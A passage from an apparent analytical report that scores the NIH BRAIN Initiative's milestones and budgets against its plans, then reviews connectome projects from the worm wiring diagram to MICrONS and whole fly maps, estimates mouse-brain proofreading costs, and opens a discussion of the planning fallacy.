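The group replaced a single rising number with seven priority areas. It proposed to spend fiscal years 2016 to 2020 mainly building tools and 2021 to 2025 mainly using them to make discoveries. (A US fiscal year starts the previous October.) The group said the most important outcome would be "a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function", but set no date for it.

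It did set dated milestones for many smaller goals across its priority areas, some as precise as the 2013 targets. The group wanted instruments that could record 10,000 to 100,000 neurons in a behaving mammal by fiscal 2020, and 1 to 10 million by fiscal 2025. The low end of the 2025 range matched the Brain Activity Map's final target, with a deadline two and a half years earlier.

The members wanted a way to see the activity of single cells across large parts of the human brain with little or no surgery. They wrote that progress on non-invasive methods would need "new, unknown mechanisms and techniques" and that "no milestones or timelines are possible".

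The group also called the milestones "very ambitious", did not expect researchers to reach all of them on time, and warned that parts of the plan would be out of date within several years. These warnings were reasonable, but they also meant that no single missed milestone could count as a broken promise.

In 2018 NIH appointed a second working group to revise the plan for the initiative's later years. Its tasks included reviewing progress and suggesting changes to specific goals (Mott and colleagues). According to *BRAIN @ 10* (Ngai, 2024), the resulting reports inspired three large projects to extend the cell atlases to more species, develop methods for mapping the wiring of whole mammalian brains, and build tools that reach chosen cell types. NIH later added a fourth, which links detailed measurements of behaviour to brain activity.

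### What each priority area produced

The table pairs each area with something the 2014 group asked for and with the strongest result by 2025.

| Priority area | Requested in 2014 | Strongest result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types | First-draft census of all major mouse brain regions by fiscal 2025 | Whole-mouse-brain cell atlas, 2023 | Delivered about two years early |
| Wiring maps | Dense reconstruction of a zebrafish brain by fiscal 2020 | Synapse-level maps of small brains and pieces of mouse cortex | Belongs with the connectome projects |
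| Recording | 1 to 10 million neurons in a behaving mammal by fiscal 2025 | About 1 million mouse neurons, 2021 | Delivered at the low end, without single spikes |
| Control | 10,000 cells under independent control by fiscal 2023 | Genetic tools for switching cells on and off | No published count in Ngai's review |
| Theory | "Detailed understanding" of learning mechanisms by fiscal 2020 | Models of particular circuits | Not delivered on a plain reading |
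| Human neuroscience | Joint teams of clinicians, scientists and engineers | Research with surgical patients and early trials of implants | Teams delivered, treatments unproven |
| Integration | Understanding of mental function, no date | New findings on memory, movement and speech | No deadline to miss |

The cell atlas is the clearest success. To build it, researchers measured which genes individual cells were using, mostly by sequencing their RNA, and grouped cells with similar patterns into types. They then mapped where each type occurs in the brain. Ngai, who directs the initiative, reports that they sequenced more than 32 million cells and found over 5,000 types in the mouse brain. Researchers also produced draft atlases of human and other primate brains, although the 2014 group had asked only for selected regions in those species.

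In 2014, NIH funded ten pilot projects to develop and test methods for the atlas. In 2017, once the pilots had shown which methods could be scaled up, it started a larger network and planned to invest $250 million over five years. More than 250 researchers worked on the atlas. Ngai describes this staged approach as "think big, start small, scale fast". Blue Brain also started small, but its team scaled up a model whose wiring rules it could not fully check. The NIH pilot teams could test their sequencing methods on real tissue before NIH spent the larger sum.

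The figure of 5,000 types depends partly on how finely researchers divide the groups. NIH's working group had warned that scientists did not agree on what a neuronal type is and that some types might not have sharp boundaries. This uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict, since the milestone was a first draft that covered all major regions, and anyone can check the coverage.

The working group also wanted genetic access to at least 200 mouse cell types by fiscal 2025, meaning a reliable way to deliver a gene to those cells and no others. Ngai describes the project developing these tools but does not say how many cell types researchers can access.

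Electrodes fill part of the gap that calcium imaging leaves, because they measure voltage directly and so detect single spikes, but each one picks up only nearby cells. The working group wanted silicon probes with hundreds to thousands of contacts and built-in electronics by fiscal 2020. Ngai writes that high-density electrodes and imaging systems can now monitor "thousands, if not millions" of neurons at once. The lower figure presumably applies to electrodes and the higher one to imaging, though he does not separate the two. Even thousands would be a large gain over the tens to hundreds typical in 2014.

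The boldest schedule was for controlling neurons, mainly with optogenetics, a method that makes chosen cells respond to light. The group thought researchers should be able to control 100 cells independently in fiscal 2021 and then ten times as many each year, with a million as an "ambitious goal". Researchers could then play a recorded pattern of activity back into a brain and test whether it caused the behaviour. Ngai's review, published in the ninth year of the plan, mentions more light-sensitive and drug-sensitive tools but does not give the number of cells controlled, which would have been more informative here than for any other milestone.

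The group did set dates for some kinds of understanding. Within five years it wanted a detailed account of the mechanisms behind different forms of learning and a mechanistic account of how the brain starts, controls and stops movements. In 2024 Ngai wrote that "for the most part, we still do not understand the brain's underlying computational logic". He also listed new insights into memory, navigation, speech and other functions, but by any ordinary meaning of "detailed understanding", research did not reach the milestone by 2020.

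The human research has the most direct benefit for patients. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in people's brains to treat conditions such as epilepsy, and these patients can agree to take part in experiments at the same time. Ngai credits this and related work with the first demonstrations of implants that let paralysed people communicate. Researchers have also tried personalised stimulation for severe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and other conditions. NIH funded many of these studies directly or supported the technology earlier. Ngai acknowledges that larger trials still have to confirm the results.

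The plan also set milestones for data sharing, which was one of its principles and not one of the seven areas. The 2014 group wanted "integrated repositories" and thought platforms for the main types of data could be ready within five years. By 2025 the initiative had almost 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) of data, but NIH had not integrated the nine archives that held it, so researchers who wanted to combine datasets had to search several of them.

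### What reviewers found

Most published assessments come from people who run the initiative. Mott and colleagues, whose 2018 article briefly reported progress on each priority area, were NIH officials, and two of them directed the institutes that lead the initiative. Ngai directs the programme he reviewed. Both articles are useful for facts about what NIH funded, but neither goes through the 2014 milestones one by one. Ngai covers the cell atlas, for example, but does not mention the control schedule.

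A more systematic study, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, appeared in the journal *eLife* in 2025. It covers the grants for research on brain circuits and for computational models, and analyses how much the initiative added to funding in these fields, how often other scientists cited the resulting papers, how much attention the papers received on social media and how widely researchers used some of the tools. The journal's editors called the summary useful but the evidence for impact "incomplete", because the study had no comparison group of other funded grants.

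The researchers had compared citations of BRAIN papers with the median for the field. One reviewer pointed out that papers from almost any competitive programme should exceed that median, because applicants have to compete for grants. Above-average citations might therefore reflect the selection of good applicants rather than anything special about the initiative. The reviewer guessed that this was not the explanation but wanted evidence.

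In reply, the researchers added a group of ordinary NIH project grants (R01s) from fiscal years 2014 to 2022, which had come through the agency's general call for proposals. They compared publications, citations and productivity per dollar. This partly answers the objection about selection. However, many BRAIN grants went to teams that built tools, and a team can spend years on an instrument before anyone cites it, so productivity per dollar may understate their value. Citations also don't measure whether researchers reached the 2014 milestones. Someone outside NIH would have to check each milestone in the plan.

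### The money, planned and received

The 2014 group had not done a detailed cost analysis, and it called its own budget estimates "extremely optimistic". The estimates excluded the cost of taking new stimulating or recording devices through approval for human use, which might be $100 million to $200 million for a single device.

NIH committed $40 million in fiscal 2014 and $100 million in fiscal 2015. The group wanted annual funding to reach the plan's $400 million by fiscal 2020, and $500 million after that. By November 2018, according to Mott and colleagues, NIH had made more than 500 awards worth nearly $1 billion. Congress supplied part of the money through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law on medical research.

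For several years the initiative received more money than it had asked for. By 2023 it had grown into a $680 million programme, according to *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, a report by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. That was 36 per cent above the plan. After cuts, the budget for fiscal 2025 was $321 million, 36 per cent below the plan even before allowing for inflation.

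For fiscal 2026, the House and Senate appropriations committees proposed increasing the budget by $108 million, or about a third, to roughly $429 million. That is still well below the 2023 level. Congress had not yet passed the bill when The Transmitter reported the proposal.

The cuts do not explain the milestones that researchers missed by 2020, because the budget was still growing then. They matter more for work that was due around 2025 and for the four large projects that NIH started after the second working group reported.

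### The 2025 roadmap

In November 2025 NIH published *Inventing the Future*, a plan for the next ten years dated August 2025. Its four "innovation domains" are connecting the initiative's separate data archives, developing treatments that act on particular brain circuits, research on the human brain, and exchanges between neuroscience and AI.

The roadmap also lists five deliverables planned "within 10 years": an AI-powered system for searching the initiative's data, a set of "fundamental principles of brain function" to inform research on natural intelligence and AI, treatment platforms, clear routes from laboratory findings to therapies, and brain-inspired health devices.

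J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, told The Transmitter that the roadmap "doesn't give you something to argue with". He found it scientifically reasonable and thought long-range goals were helpful, but complained that it was ambiguous about how the initiative would achieve them.

A comparison with the 2014 plan supports him. That plan gave numbers for neurons, cell types and dollars, but the new one has no budget and almost no quantities. Nobody could prove in 2035 that NIH had failed to find some "fundamental principles". The main exception is the data system. In the first two years, NIH intends to agree on common standards for describing data and to let researchers search all the archives at once. Outsiders can check whether it has done both. These goals resemble what the 2014 group wanted within five years, so the initiative has in effect given itself another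 decade to build the data system.

Longer scoping plans underlie the roadmap. NIH (2025) calls them "evolving" and intends them as a basis for discussion. Its officials say the initiative will take "many steps, but not every step" and rely on partners for the rest. This is realistic, since NIH does not sell medical devices, but it makes it harder to say who would be responsible if a deliverable never arrived.

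The vagueness may come partly from how NIH wrote the document. Outside neuroscientists had chaired the two earlier working groups and held public discussions. This time Ngai asked about 100 people who work for the initiative to "dream big", compiled their answers and then sought comments from outside researchers. Moriel Zelikowsky, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, said the new priorities left no place at NIH for some risky proposals.

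Other critics doubted that the initiative could carry out any ten-year plan under current conditions. The National Institute of Mental Health, one of the two institutes that lead it, had been without a permanent director since June 2024. The Trump administration had removed Walter Koroshetz as director of the other, the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. Joshua Sanes of Harvard expected that if politics continued in the same direction, the goals "would not be accomplished in the United States in the next 10 years". Eve Marder of Brandeis University said planning a decade ahead might be a waste of time when nobody knew what would happen to science funding in the next year.

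Sanes and Marder both belonged to the 2014 working group, so they may prefer their own kind of plan. But their objection is about money and leadership, and the fall in the budget supports it.

### Better forecasting or safer goals

The BRAIN Initiative kept its dated promises better than Blue Brain or the Human Brain Project did, partly because its planners forecast well. They started from measured performance, such as the number of neurons that existing methods could record, and set milestones in the same units. They tested methods in pilot projects before paying for the full atlas. Unlike Markram, they gave no dates for goals that depended on methods nobody yet had.

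Some of the goals were also very easy to meet. Any new electrode would satisfy a goal to develop "improved methods", and researchers had reached the Brain Activity Map group's first numerical target in zebrafish almost as soon as the group set it. The 2014 plan contained dozens of milestones, so researchers would probably meet some of them even if the project went badly, and officials could choose which ones to describe. NIH never published a full list of which goals researchers had met and which they had missed.

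A fairer test uses only the milestones precise enough to judge as met or missed. The initiative met those for the cell atlas and the million-neuron recording, with the reservations about cell types and speed, but missed those for understanding learning and movement. The schedule for control and the goal of reaching 200 cell types remain unscored.

The sample is small, but in both successes researchers already had a working method and needed to apply it to far more cells. The failures required new explanations of how circuits work, and the planners were no better than anyone else at predicting when those would come. Extra money and better instruments had not produced those explanations by 2024, when Ngai wrote that the brain's logic was still mostly unknown.

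The initiative's leaders avoided the kind of public failure that Markram suffered by promising tools. Tools were the stated aim from the launch, so this was not goal drift. The initiative's good record therefore applies to instruments and inventories, and is much weaker evidence about when neuroscientists will understand or reproduce a brain. Researchers still have until March 2028 to meet one precise promise from 2013, which is to observe a million neurons by a markedly less invasive method.

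## Connectome projects, from MRI maps to fly and mouse wiring diagrams, 2010 to 2026

In 2014 NIH's working group asked for circuit diagrams of whole brains. Researchers already had one complete wiring diagram, a synapse-level map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that a group in Cambridge, England, published in 1986. That map is the best available guide to the value of a finished connectome, because scientists have had forty years to use it.

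### The worm's wiring diagram

The biologist Sydney Brenner started the project because he wanted to find out how genes build a nervous system and how a nervous system produces behaviour. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), Brenner looked for a tiny animal whose every neural connection he could describe. He tried several species before settling on the worm. In 1969 he hired John White, a physics graduate, to trace the neurons with a computer.

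White had to write the computer's operating system before he could start on the tracing software. The finished system never worked well enough, because the room-sized computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory. Gerry Rubin, who joined the laboratory as a graduate student in 1971, recalled in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) that the group took about two years to realise its computers were far too weak.

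White and the technician Eileen Southgate then traced the neurons by hand. Southgate printed the electron-microscope images as large photographs and followed each neuron from one print to the next, marking it with its own coloured number. None of their image series covered the whole nervous system, so they combined images from several worms into one diagram. The diagram included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The work took 15 years, at a rate of about 20 neurons a year.

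The tracing was very accurate, and biologists who later made the worm's neurons glow with a fluorescent protein found only one mistake. But the diagram was less complete than its reputation suggests. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in the connections of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. Earlier researchers had filled the gap by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

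The worm's wiring diagram suggested explanations for some behaviours. It showed one set of motor neurons for crawling forwards, another for crawling backwards, and control neurons that switch between them. It also linked touch-sensitive cells in the head to the backward circuit and those in the tail to the forward circuit, which fits the worm's movement away from touch. Biologists tested these ideas by killing the cells with a laser. Worms without the touch cells no longer responded to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair.

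Most other behaviour, such as finding food, learning and choosing between competing needs, depends on densely connected neurons in the head. A signal can pass between almost any two of them in a few steps, so no separate circuits stood out. The images also did not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, and they could not capture hormones that carry signals between neurons without synapses.

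*Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a 2019 review, concluded that wiring alone cannot predict how the worm's nervous system produces behaviour. Emmons, whose laboratory completed the wiring diagram of the male worm's tail, wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (2024) that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown. The worm's wiring diagram helped biologists most when they used it to choose experiments, but it did not replace those experiments.

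### The Human Connectome Project

NIH's Human Connectome Project used MRI, so its maps are much coarser than the worm's wiring diagram. They show large fibre bundles and which brain regions' activity rises and falls together.

In May 2009 NIH invited bids for one award of up to $30 million over five years. According to *The Human Connectome Project* (Elam, Glasser and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the project's main consortium, NIH wanted better imaging tools, an easy way to share the results, and data from "up to hundreds" of healthy adults. Seven groups applied. In 2010 NIH gave the full $30 million to a consortium of Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Minnesota and the University of Oxford. NIH also gave a smaller consortium $8.5 million over three years to develop a more powerful scanner, as NIMH announced. The two grants total $38.5 million, so the advertised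 $40 million was probably rounded.

The main consortium set its own target of 1,200 people. It wanted to recruit twins and their siblings because comparing them lets researchers estimate how much genes shape the brain, and such estimates need large samples. To afford a sample that size, it dropped a plan to map chemical receptors with another kind of scan.

The consortium spent the first two years testing scanners and software. It collected data from August 2012 to October 2015 and released the data from its last new participants on 1 March 2017, according to *Announcing the 1200 Subject Data Release!* (Elam, 2017). The table compares that release with the plan.

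| Data | Planned | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with any data | 1,200 | 1,206 |
| Participants with a structural brain scan | 1,200 | 1,113 |
| Participants with all four kinds of standard MRI scan | 1,200 | 889 |
| Participants scanned in a stronger 7-tesla machine | 200 | 184 |
| Participants with magnetic recordings of brain activity | 100 | 95 |

The project scanned 93 per cent of its target number of people and obtained the complete set of standard scans for 74 per cent of the target. Even the smaller group meets NIH's original request for hundreds of people. Elam and colleagues say the consortium met its core goals in "just over 6 years" instead of five, a schedule ratio of about 1.2, so it delivered slightly late.

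The consortium also kept its promise to share the data. By 2021 other researchers had downloaded or received more than 27 petabytes and published 1,538 papers that acknowledged using the data. In 2025 the Human Connectome Project released the old scans again, reprocessed with better methods. Elam and colleagues were reporting on their own work, but anyone who registers can download and count the scans.

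In 2010 David Van Essen, one of the leaders of the Human Connectome Project, said it would pave the way to understanding how brain circuits change with age and differ in mental illness. The project's 1,200 volunteers were healthy and aged 22 to 35, so their scans could not show either. NIH paid for separate projects on children, older people and patients, which copied the original project's methods. Van Essen did not say when this understanding would come, so he missed no deadline.

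### How electron-microscopy connectomics works

Almost every step of electron-microscopy connectomics has changed since Southgate's coloured pens. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe how the MICrONS teams mapped a piece of one mouse's brain:

1. Technicians preserved the tissue and cut it into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. They worked in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the machine before it ruined several sections in a row.
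2. Five automated electron microscopes photographed 26,652 of the sections at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. This took six months and produced two petabytes of images.
3. Software stitched the images of each section together, lined up neighbouring sections and corrected for cracks and folds. The part used for the map contained about 95 million separate images.
4. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, predicted which neighbouring points belonged to the same cell. Other software then joined those points into neurons.
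5. A second network found the synapses and matched each one to its sending and receiving cells.
6. People and programs proofread the result.

Bae and colleagues compared the software's output with 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand. About 96 per cent of the synapses the software reported were real, and it found 89 per cent of the real ones.

Following the cells was harder. A neuron receives most of its signals through thick branches called dendrites and sends signals through an axon, which can be extremely thin and run for millimetres. Where an image is damaged, the software may lose track of the axon. This error, called a false split, makes the neuron appear to have fewer connections than it has. The software may also join pieces of two different cells. This is called a false merge, and it makes connections appear that do not exist.

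False merges can ruin a scientific result. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, a companion paper, describes a search for pairs of neurons linked by four or more synapses. The unproofread map contained more than 10,000 such pairs, and automatic proofreading identified about 97 per cent of them as false merges.

### What MICrONS delivered

In 1979 Francis Crick said neuroscientists should not bother to ask for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. IARPA asked for almost exactly that in its MICrONS programme. Scientific American reported in 2016 that the teams would map "the complete circuitry" of their cubic millimetre within five years and record its neurons during visual perception and learning.

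The teams took different approaches. David Cox at Harvard planned to train rats to recognise objects before his colleague Jeff Lichtman sliced and imaged their brain tissue. Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine worked on mice with the Allen Institute and Princeton University. Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to avoid most of the microscopy by giving every neuron its own DNA "barcode" and chemically joining the barcodes at synapses, a method nobody had yet made work.

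The cubic-millimetre map came from Tolias's team. Baylor researchers filmed the mouse's neurons with calcium imaging in 14 sessions while it was on a treadmill watching videos. They then sent the mouse to the Allen Institute for slicing and microscopy, and Princeton researchers traced the cells. The team first released the data in mid-2021, with a draft of the main paper. *Nature* published the final version on 9 April 2025, as one of a set of ten papers in *Nature* and related journals.

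The map is not a complete circuit. By September 2024 software and proofreaders had separated 84,035 neurons, but the proofreaders had worked on the axons of only 1,433, or 1.7 per cent, and not all of those to their full length. For one study, researchers traced the complete axons and dendrites of 85 excitatory neurons. The team did no proofreading in the smaller of the map's two parts, which it had processed separately after having to change the cutting knife.

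The unproofread neurons are still useful because the software traces thick dendrites reliably, and about 99 per cent of the inputs it assigned to a neuron were correct. A proofread axon therefore leads to real partners, although some remain unknown. One fully proofread cell made 1,412 synapses, and the team could link each of 1,053 to a single identified cell. The other 359 ended on fragments that nobody had attached to a neuron.

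The team recorded the activity of an estimated 75,909 neurons in the living animal but matched only some of them to the map. Experts manually matched 15,439 cells in the electron-microscope images to their recorded activity. Two independent automatic methods agreed on matches for 29,620 cells, and these matches agreed with the experts' 89 per cent of the time.

| Promised in 2016 | Published by 2025 | Verdict |
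|---|---|---|
| A cubic millimetre of rodent cortex | About 0.93 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, first released in mid-2021 | Delivered, a few months late at most |
| Activity of 100,000 neurons | About 76,000 | Delivered at three quarters of the number |
| Recordings during perception and learning tasks | Recordings while the mouse watched videos | Perception delivered, learning not |
| Complete circuitry between all the neurons | Proofread axons for 1.7 per cent of neurons | Not delivered |
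| Better machine-learning algorithms | Models of how the mouse's neurons respond | Not delivered |

The schedule ratio was about 1.1 for the first public data, about 1.8 for the *Nature* papers, and at least 2.1 for the complete circuitry as of December 2026. Teams could plan the imaging and automatic tracing because they already had working methods to scale up, but proofreading delayed the rest of the work.

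### The machine-learning aim

IARPA funded the programme mainly to improve machine learning rather than to advance neuroscience. Its programme description, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, promised to "revolutionize machine learning". IARPA wanted algorithms drawn from the cortex to eventually learn from a single example, sort unlabelled data into groups, and identify the parts of a scene. The algorithms were to approach "human-like proficiency", but the description set no test score or date. Clay Reid of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that IARPA hoped "to get inspiration from biology to do the next iteration of machine learning".

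Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, argued that a wiring diagram would make it easier to turn a theory of perception into working code. Programmers have to make millions of small choices to do this, and most combinations work badly. If researchers could read the brain's own settings from its circuits, they would have far fewer combinations to try. David Mumford, a mathematician outside the project, admired the plan to collect the data but was "a little more skeptical" about transferring the results to artificial networks.

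The published results support Mumford. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial neural network that learned from recordings of the mouse's neurons and could predict how they would respond to new kinds of images. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used a network of this kind to measure what each neuron responds to, compared the results with the wiring, and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, across the layers of the cortex and between visual areas. These discoveries about the brain depended on machine learning. Bae and colleagues do not list any improvement to machine learning among the programme's main findings.

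Part of the difficulty is that IARPA wanted the brain's learning rules, which describe how synapses change with experience, but an electron microscope captures dead tissue at a single moment. The mouse also did not learn a task during the recordings. Researchers can form hypotheses about learning from these images but cannot observe it directly.

The MICrONS Consortium still names advancing machine learning as the purpose of the work, so the goal counts as undelivered rather than replaced. The data are public, so a later algorithm could still draw on them. In 2016 Lichtman argued that the project could not fail, because nobody had seen a piece of brain at this scale and any result would be informative. That is a good argument for exploratory science, but IARPA had also promised a specific use for the results.

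### From part of a fly's brain to its whole nervous system

Rubin's campus, Janelia, is a Howard Hughes Medical Institute research centre in Virginia. In 2020 researchers there and at Google published a map of about 25,000 neurons in the central part of a female fruit fly's brain. The map showed individual synapses but covered less than a fifth of the brain's neurons.

The first complete map of an adult fly's brain used a different set of images, which Janelia scientists had published in 2018. A group based at Princeton traced the neurons automatically and put the results on a website called FlyWire. Researchers from many laboratories then proofread the map over three years, according to Mala Murthy, one of the project's leaders, who spoke at a 2025 meeting (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies® (BRAIN) Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) Meeting*,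 2025). Software detected the synapses and predicted which chemical each neuron uses to send signals, information that the worm's map had lacked.

The FlyWire team published the finished map in nine *Nature* papers in October 2024. It covered about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million connections, according to the BRAIN Initiative's review of that year. The images had appeared six years earlier, and proofreading took about half of that time. The team averaged about 23,000 neurons a year, more than a thousand times the worm group's pace, though with far more people.

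That map covered only the brain, not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. By May 2025 Murthy was working with Wei-Chung Allen Lee to proofread a single map of a female's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced on 3 September, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, that Janelia, Google and their partners had mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male.

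The male fly map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report. Three studies published with the map examined vision, taste and social behaviour. Because a map of the female brain already existed, biologists could compare the complete wiring of the two sexes for the first time.

The published synapse totals are a poor basis for comparing the male and female fly maps. International Business Times reported over 300 million synaptic connections in the male, about six times the figure for the female brain. The male map has only about a fifth more neurons, even including the nerve cord, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two teams detected and counted synapses.

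Neither fly map had a public deadline, so neither has a schedule ratio. The 2014 BRAIN plan did set a deadline of fiscal 2020 for a dense reconstruction of a zebrafish brain. A young zebrafish's brain is small enough to map with current methods, but in September 2026 researchers were still building the connectome. The milestone counts as not delivered, with a schedule ratio of about 2 by December 2026.

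### Dates and costs for a whole mouse brain

The proportional increase in neurons from fly to mouse is about as large as the increase from worm to fly. Going from a worm wiring diagram to a fly one took 38 years, though for much of that time nobody was trying, because computers were too weak and the first attempt had been so laborious. At the pace of the FlyWire project, mapping a mouse brain would take about 3,000 years.

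NIH tried to change that pace in 2023 with a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS (BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales). NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders, announced 11 grants worth about $150 million over five years. Five support electron-microscopy methods for the mouse brain, and three support barcoding methods like the one Lee had proposed for MICrONS. The other three support imaging of human and monkey brains, mainly to map fibres between regions rather than single synapses.

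The announcement promised technologies but gave no date or total cost for a complete mouse map. A later call for proposals, which NJIT posted for its researchers, required applicants to develop methods that could scale up to brain-wide mapping "in a subsequent five-year follow-on period, if not earlier". The first grants end in 2028, so a five-year follow-on would end in about 2033, or later for teams that joined later.

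This is a forecast of when mapping should become possible, and it depends on money that NIH has not promised. The notes of the 2025 meeting are worded less carefully and state that BRAIN CONNECTS "plans to generate whole brain connectomes" of larger mammals such as mice or primates. Readers of those notes could easily expect a finished map, although the programme set out to develop the tools.

Lichtman's centre at Harvard has the clearest intermediate target. According to *BRAIN CONNECTS*, NIH's summary of the grant, his team will image 10 cubic millimetres of a mouse's hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. That is about 11 times the volume of the MICrONS map. The team calls this a feasibility test, because the whole brain is 50 times larger than the planned volume. The grant runs until August 2028, so the target is not yet due.

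MICrONS used five microscopes for six months to image about 0.93 cubic millimetres. At that speed, the same five machines would need about 270 years to image a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain. Finishing in five years would require about 270 microscopes. The images would take up roughly an exabyte, or a thousand petabytes.

The cost of mapping a whole mouse brain is hard to predict. According to Drug Target Review, Lichtman's project received $30 million from NIH and $3 million from Harvard and Princeton, or about $3.3 million per cubic millimetre. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.7 billion. At the MICrONS rate of $100 million for roughly one cubic millimetre, it would cost about $50 billion.

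Neither sum is a realistic budget. IARPA's money also paid for three teams, recordings from living animals and research on algorithms, and the Allen Institute received only $18.7 million of it. Lichtman's figure includes the development of tools that a larger project could reuse, but his team has not yet delivered the map at that price. The thirtyfold difference between the two rates mainly shows that the cost of a single project is a poor basis for estimates.

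The programme's other large result so far is a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, published in May 2024 with about 150 million connections. The researchers released proofreading tools with the data so that others could continue correcting the map.

### What it would take to proofread a mouse

Even with unlimited microscopes, a mouse project would have to correct the tracing. Bae and colleagues' figures from MICrONS give a rough idea of the labour. An axon needed 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader could make 400 to 600 axon extensions a week.

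Suppose a proofreader makes 500 corrections in a 40-hour week, or 12.5 an hour. An axon that needs 500 corrections then takes 40 hours. The total number of hours for a whole brain is

*H* = *N* × (*e* / *r*) × (1 − *a*),

where *N* is the number of neurons, *e* the corrections each one needs, *r* the corrections a person makes in an hour, and *a* the share that software makes correctly without help. For a mouse with 70 million neurons and no automation, *H* is 70 million × 40, or 2.8 billion hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, this comes to 1.4 million years of work for one person.

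At only 100 corrections per axon, the total would be 280,000 years, and at 1,000 it would be 2.8 million years. Proofreading the MICrONS map at 40 hours per neuron would have taken about 1,700 years of work, which explains why the team corrected so few axons.

The next table keeps the middle figure of 500 corrections and adds an assumed labour cost of $25 an hour.

| Share of corrections made by software | Corrections left for people, per neuron | Years of work for one person | Labour cost |
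|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1.4 million | $70 billion |
| 90 per cent | 50 | 140,000 | $7 billion |
| 99 per cent | 5 | 14,000 | $700 million |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.5 | 1,400 | $70 million |

A project with 1,000 proofreaders working for five years would have 5,000 person-years of labour. To finish in that time, its software would have to make about 99.6 per cent of the corrections, leaving fewer than two per neuron for people to make. If the software made 90 per cent, the project would need 28,000 proofreaders for five years.

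The estimate could be too low or too high. Many axons in the MICrONS map extended beyond the block of tissue, so proofreaders never had to follow them to the end. In a whole brain they would, and each neuron would need more corrections. People would also have to check a sample of the software's corrections, which the table leaves out. On the other hand, many of a mouse's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum, which may need fewer corrections. Better images would also prevent errors, since folds in the sections caused many of the mistakes in MICrONS.

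Automation had started to help by 2024, but it was far from 99 per cent. The MICrONS release contained just over a million edits, and the NEURD software had made more than 164,000 of them, or about 16 per cent. It mostly removed false merges, which it could recognise because they gave neurons impossible shapes, such as an axon with far too many branches. Proofreaders spent the most time extending broken axons, and the labour estimate above is based on that task.

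For the male fly, Michał Januszewski of Google said his team used a generative model, a program that produces realistic images, to fill the small gaps between blocks of tissue so that tracing could continue across them. A newer Google system, PATHFINDER, trains on artificial data to make tracing faster and more accurate. People still had to check the results and identify neuron types. By September 2026, no mapping team had shown that its software could reduce the human work on a mouse brain to two corrections per neuron.

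## Whether the planning fallacy explains the missed deadlines

Blue Brain, the BRAIN Initiative and MICrONS each missed at least one deadline. The planning fallacy may explain this, but the evidence for it comes mostly from student assignments and large construction projects. Brain projects differ from both, so the explanation also has to fit their own records.

### Experiments on the planning fallacy

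Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They argued that most people take the inside view, concentrating on the details of their own case. They wrote that scientists and writers are "notoriously prone" to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have often been late before.

Part of their explanation is that a delay can be likely even when each possible cause is unlikely. A builder finishes on time only if suppliers deliver, workers do not strike and the weather holds. If a project has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that all ten are on time is only 35 per cent.

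Planners often add a margin for delays, but Kahneman and Tversky thought these margins were usually too small, because planners start from their first estimate and stay close to it. They recommended starting from the average for similar projects instead. The forecaster then moves towards their own estimate, but only as far as such estimates deserve trust. A simple way to write this is

corrected forecast = average + *k* × (own estimate − average),

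where *k* is 0 if the forecaster's own estimates have no predictive value and 1 if they are perfect. Take the family that expects a new kitchen in six weeks when the neighbours' kitchens took twelve. If *k* is 0.25, they should expect 10.5 weeks.

Kahneman and Tversky presented their procedure as a suggestion that nobody had systematically tested. They also noted that some questions have hardly any similar cases to learn from, such as when researchers will find a cure for leukaemia. The date of the first complete brain simulation is probably another such question.

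In the first study of *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would submit their honours theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a schedule ratio of about 1.6. Only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later, so the predictions still contained useful information.

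In the second study, 104 students predicted when they would finish tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and they took about 1.8 times as long as they expected. Students who knew the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, so they seem to have believed their forecasts rather than just wanting to make a good impression.

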